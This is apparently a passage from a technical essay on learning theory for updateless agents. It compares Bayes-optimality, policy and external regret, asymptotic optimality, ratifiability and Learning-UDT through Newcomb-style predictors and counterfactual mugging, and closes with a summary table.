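An updateless agent learns if its possible environments form a countable learnable class and its prior gives each of them nonzero probability. This follows from the theorem, sketched in the section on regret, that Bayes-optimal policies learn every such class. Hutter proved the theorem for a growing horizon T in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a version in which the discount factor approaches 1. Both versions assume that environments respond only to the agent's acts.

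### From Bayes-optimality to vanishing regret

Let w(ν) be the prior probability of environment ν, and R_ν(π) the policy regret of π in ν over T rounds. The Bayesian regret of π is the average of R_ν(π) over the class, weighted by the prior. The proof has three steps:

1. The Bayesian regret of a learning family grows more slowly than T. In an infinite class, a finite number of members carry nearly all of the prior, and the average regret in each of these vanishes. The other members add little because rewards are bounded. With prior weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and rewards between 0 and 15, all members after the tenth together add less than 0.015 per round.
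2. The Bayes-optimal policy has no higher Bayesian regret than the learning family, because it minimises this average.
3. Regret is never negative, so dividing the average by w(μ) gives a bound on the regret in the true environment μ.

If B is the Bayes-optimal policy for horizon T and L is the learning family's policy for the same horizon, then

$$R_\mu(B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)R_\nu(B)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)R_\nu(L),$$

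and the right side divided by T goes to zero.

The proof also bounds how slowly the Bayes-optimal policy learns. If L loses at most some amount in every environment, B loses at most that amount divided by w(μ) in environment μ. Hutter applies this to finite classes of Markov decision processes in which some policy keeps returning to every state. Over T steps, a learner can act at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then follow the best plan for the transition probabilities it has estimated, for an average loss of order T^(−1/3). With a million steps, it explores for about 10,000 and loses about 0.01 per step, ignoring constants. The Bayes-optimal policy has the same rate, but its bound is 100 times larger in an environment with a prior probability of 0.01.

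The proof uses only the values of whole policies, so it also covers predictors that read the policy. It fails if the predictor responds to how the agent chose its policy, because the same policy could then earn different amounts. A predictor with a sharp threshold may leave the agent without a best policy. In that case, the agent can choose a policy whose expected total is within 1 of the upper limit, which adds at most 1/w(μ) to the bound on total regret.

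Matolcsi also proves that a countable class is learnable if every finite part of it is. He numbers the environments and, for each horizon, picks a policy that has average regret below 1/n in each of the first n, with n as large as possible. Since n grows without bound as the horizon grows, average regret goes to zero in every environment. This argument again needs only the regrets of whole policies. For example, an agent can learn the class that contains, for every m, a forgetting predictor that fills the box again after m rounds of one-boxing, although a larger m takes longer to learn.

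For an updating agent, the second step fails because the acts that are best after each history may not form a Bayes-optimal policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, if an agent knows for certain which predictor it faces, its class has only one member and is trivially learnable. If the agent updates, it still earns 5 per round instead of 10, so its regret is 5T.

### When it pays to try one-boxing

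The theorem fixes the prior and then lets the horizon grow, so it guarantees little for any particular horizon. Suppose the agent faces the act-matching predictor with probability q, which fills the box exactly when the agent one-boxes in that round, and that otherwise the box is always empty. Two-boxing yields 5 in both worlds, while one-boxing yields 10 with the predictor and nothing without it.

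An agent that never one-boxes earns 5T. If it one-boxes in round 1 and continues only if the box was full, it expects

$$q\cdot 10T+(1-q)\cdot 5(T-1)\;=\;5T+5q(T+1)-5.$$

Trying is therefore better when q exceeds 1/(T + 1), or about 1% for T = 100.

At q = 0.005 and T = 100, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries, and its regret is 500 if the predictor is real. With the same q and T ≥ 200, it tries in round 1, and its regret is 0 with the predictor and 5 without it. At T = 199 the two policies are equally good. Never trying then has a regret of 5 × 199 = 995 with the predictor. Trying once has a Bayesian regret of 0.995 × 5 = 4.975, and dividing this by w(μ) = 0.005 also gives 995, so the factor 1/w(μ) in the theorem cannot be improved in general.

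Any positive q is enough once T is large, but for any given T some priors have too small a q. With a constant discount factor γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is again 1/101 at γ = 0.99, and it doesn't fall over time. An agent with a smaller q never tries, so it has a gap of 5 forever if the predictor is real. So Bayes-optimality can conflict with asymptotic optimality even in a learnable class of two environments.

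An agent that maximises its worst case over both worlds never tries either, however long it lives, because trying guarantees only 5(T − 1), while never trying guarantees 5T. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a "classical mixture", which weights the hypotheses by a prior, from a "Knightian mixture", which has no weights and scores a policy by its worst result under any of the hypotheses. Only the classical mixture lets the agent learn in this example.

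Incomplete hypotheses are compatible with learning if the agent has a prior over them and scores a policy by its worst case under each hypothesis separately. Matolcsi points out that the three-step proof then works unchanged. If a countable class of incomplete hypotheses is learnable, the policies that score best learn it.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post considered a stricter standard, that the agent must converge to the best policy for a true hypothesis, and saw a problem with it. Suppose the agent loses 1 whenever it sees observation 1, and loses 0.1 whenever it plays act B. Under the hypothesis that anything may happen, the worst case is observation 1 in every round, so the agent should never play B. But it may also be true that B prevents observation 1, and under that hypothesis the agent should always play B. Both hypotheses are then true, and no policy is best for both. Low regret avoids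 this conflict because it limits only the total loss. An agent that always plays B loses 0.1 per round, which is no more than the lowest loss it could guarantee under either hypothesis.

### Low policy regret and ratifiability

Bell and colleagues point out that the optimal policy is ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in the running example. An agent can therefore achieve both low policy regret and ratifiability in the first problem, but not in the second.

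For problems with a single state, a short calculation explains the difference. Let q_π(b) be the expected reward of act b while the predictor responds to policy π, and let V(π) be the value of π. Suppose the agent shifts a small amount of probability from π as a whole to act b. Per unit of probability shifted, its value changes by

$$\big[q_\pi(b)-V(\pi)\big]\;+\;D_b(\pi).$$

The bracket is what the agent gains from taking b more often while the predictor's response stays fixed. D_b is the effect of the predictor's new response on the payoff from the acts the agent was already taking. A policy is ratifiable if the bracket is at most zero for every b. If a policy is optimal, the sum of the bracket and D_b must be at most zero for every b.

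If the agent always one-boxes, the bracket for two-boxing is 15 − 10 = 5, and D is −10 because shifting towards two-boxing makes the box full less often. The sum is −5, so the agent should not shift, but its policy isn't ratifiable because the bracket is positive. An optimal policy must be ratifiable if D_b is never negative, meaning that the predictor's response never penalises such a shift. In ordinary environments D_b is always zero, so optimal policies are ratifiable.

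A simpler test applies when the predictor draws its prediction from the agent's own policy and the reward M(a, b) depends only on the act a and the prediction b. If M(a, b) = M(b, a) for every a and b, then D_b equals the bracket and the sum is twice the bracket, so every optimal policy is ratifiable. Death in Damascus passes because the man survives equally well whether he goes to Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus or the other way round. Its asymmetric version and the coordination game also pass. Newcomb's problem fails because two-boxing when the predictor expected one-boxing gives a reward of 15, while one-boxing when it expected two-boxing gives 0.

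The test shows only that some policy meets both standards. A learner can still settle on a worse ratifiable policy, such as the mixed policy in the coordination game.

### Policy regret and external regret

External regret and policy regret also conflict in the running example, as the section on regret showed. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* describes a similar conflict with an opponent that reacts only to past acts. If the agent's last two acts were the same, it gets 1/2 for repeating that act and 1 for switching. If they differed, it gets 0 whatever it does.

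Repeating one act forever earns 1/2 per round, and no policy does better on average. But its external regret is also 1/2 per round, because the other act would have earned 1 in each round if the past had stayed the same. After the first few rounds, an agent that alternates between two acts earns nothing, but it has no external regret because no other act would have earned more. The paper proves that any sequence of acts with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

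An agent in a repeated game can have both low external regret and low policy regret if the other player's algorithm is stable. An algorithm is stable if changing the agent's last m acts would change the other player's act probabilities only slightly, by a total S(T) that grows more slowly than T. The agent's policy regret is then at most its external regret plus a constant times S(T). For Exp3, S(T) is m√T, so two players who both use Exp3 have low regret of both kinds. The record-based predictor isn't stable, because changing a single act changes whether the next box is full.

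This result uses a weaker form of policy regret, which replaces only the agent's last m acts. Suppose a slow predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of earlier rounds in which the agent one-boxed. Always one-boxing earns 10 per round after the start, and always two-boxing earns 5. But if an agent that always two-boxes had one-boxed for only the last m = 100 rounds, the box in round 10,000 would be full with a probability of about 1%, and one-boxing would earn about 0.1. The two-boxer therefore has no regret by this measure. The theorem helps only an agent whose opponent responds fully within m rounds.

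Low policy regret can also take longer to achieve. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* cites a 2014 result by Dekel and colleagues implying that a learner who sees only its own rewards cannot in general keep policy regret below the order of T^(2/3), even against opponents with short memories. External regret, by contrast, can grow as slowly as √T.

### Low regret and asymptotic optimality

Low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. An agent that two-boxes against the act-matching predictor in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 100 in a million rounds, but it meets only the weak form of asymptotic optimality. With a record-based predictor and a discount factor of 0.4, an agent can have low regret without meeting even the weak form. Always one-boxing loses at most 5 in total, because the best policy for T rounds differs from it only in the last round. But an agent that always one-boxes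 has a gap of 1 in nearly every round, because switching to two-boxing would raise its discounted value from 10 to 11.

Asymptotic optimality does not imply low regret either. In the same problem, always two-boxing is the best discounted policy, but it loses 5 per round compared with always one-boxing. Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that asymptotic optimality in mean does imply sublinear regret if two conditions hold:

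- The environment is recoverable. This means that an agent that has acted badly until step t can still achieve almost the same value from then on as one that has acted optimally, and the difference vanishes as t grows. (The definition is not the same as Ryabko and Hutter's.)
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

Whether an agent counts as asymptotically optimal can depend on how it weights the rounds. An agent that gives no weight to even-numbered rounds can two-box in all of them against the act-matching predictor, lose 5 each time, and still qualify.

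Recoverability is hard to satisfy with a constant discount factor. Against the record-based predictor, an agent with a factor of 0.4 can achieve 11 after one-boxing but only 5 after two-boxing, and this difference never shrinks. At a factor of 0.9, the values are 10 and 9. The difference disappears if the horizon grows. Leike suggests the weights e^(−√t)/√t. At step 10,000, about the next 940 steps hold 99% of the remaining weight, and at step 1,000,000, about the next 9,200 do. With these weights, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment to which the prior gives positive probability.

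Bayes-optimal policies can be asymptotically optimal too. Hutter repeats the three-step proof with the probabilities the agent has after observing its history, and adds a step to show that the probability of the true environment does not shrink to zero. For strong asymptotic optimality, some policy must still be able to come close to the best value in every environment when it starts from the Bayes-optimal agent's history. Leike writes that the theorem has caused great confusion because an earlier statement of it did not make clear which policy produces the history. The condition holds in the Markov decision processes above if the horizon grows, because an agent can always explore again from scratch in a small part of its horizon, but it can fail if the horizon is bounded.

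Leike's and Hutter's results do not extend to the predictor that examines the agent only once, before the first round. An agent that always one-boxes has no policy regret against this predictor, but an asymptotically optimal agent must two-box in almost every round, and its policy regret is at least 4.8 per round. No policy meets both standards, even though the agent knows its environment exactly.

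### What remains open for updateless agents

The theorem on Bayes-optimality implies that whether an updateless agent learns depends on whether its class of environments is learnable. Lizard World shows how a class can fail to be learnable. Suppose the agent faces a new counterfactual mugging every week on Earth, and in Lizard World the lizards give a weekly reward L to an agent that would refuse to pay on Earth. If the agent refuses with probability r, its average weekly regret is 4,950r on Earth and L(1 − r) in Lizard World. It can't make both regrets small, even though it sees immediately which world it is in.

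If the lizards cared only about the agent's first 50 weeks on Earth, the agent could refuse during those weeks and then pay. It would lose 247,500 on Earth, or about 25 per week over 10,000 weeks. The class would then be learnable, and an updateless agent with any prior that includes both worlds would learn it.

Low regret and Eventual Learning can conflict. If Omega uses a single coin toss for every week, and the toss is a chance event within one hypothesis, low regret requires the agent to keep paying and Eventual Learning requires it to stop. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also describes a version in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. One value of the digit is logically impossible, so it is more natural to treat the two values as separate hypotheses. The agent can then stop paying without violating the low-regret standard.

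Demski asked whether some rich prior would let an updateless agent satisfy Learning-UDT. The theorem on Bayes-optimality doesn't answer this, because an agent can make infinitely many bad decisions and still have vanishing average regret, while Learning-UDT applies to every decision after some time. The theorem also gives a separate policy for each horizon instead of one policy for an infinite lifetime, and it doesn't identify which rich classes are learnable.

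### The pairs compared

In this table, "Bayes-optimal" means that the agent chooses its whole policy in advance, unless the row says otherwise.

| Standards | Compatible | Incompatible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes-optimality and low policy regret in every environment | in countable learnable classes, if the prior excludes no member | when two worlds punish opposite first acts forever |
| Best acts after updating and low policy regret | in learnable classes of ordinary environments | in transparent Newcomb |
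| Best worst case over a whole class and low policy regret | when one policy is best in every member | when the box may always be empty and the agent must test it |
| Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality | in Markov decision processes that allow a return to every state, if the horizon grows | with a constant discount factor and a sceptical prior; with a single early prediction |
| Asymptotic optimality and low policy regret | in recoverable environments with suitable discounting | with a single early prediction |
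| Ratifiability and low policy regret | in one-state problems where swapping act and prediction leaves the reward unchanged | in Newcomb's problem with a probability-reading predictor |
| External regret and policy regret both low | against stable opponents, if only the last m acts count | in the same Newcomb's problem; against some opponents that remember two acts |
| Eventual Learning and low policy regret | in counterfactual mugging with a new coin each week; a general link is only conjectured | with one coin for all weeks, as chance within one hypothesis |
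| Updateless choice and Learning-UDT | with a new coin each week, if the agent knows the rules; open for rich priors | with one coin for all weeks |
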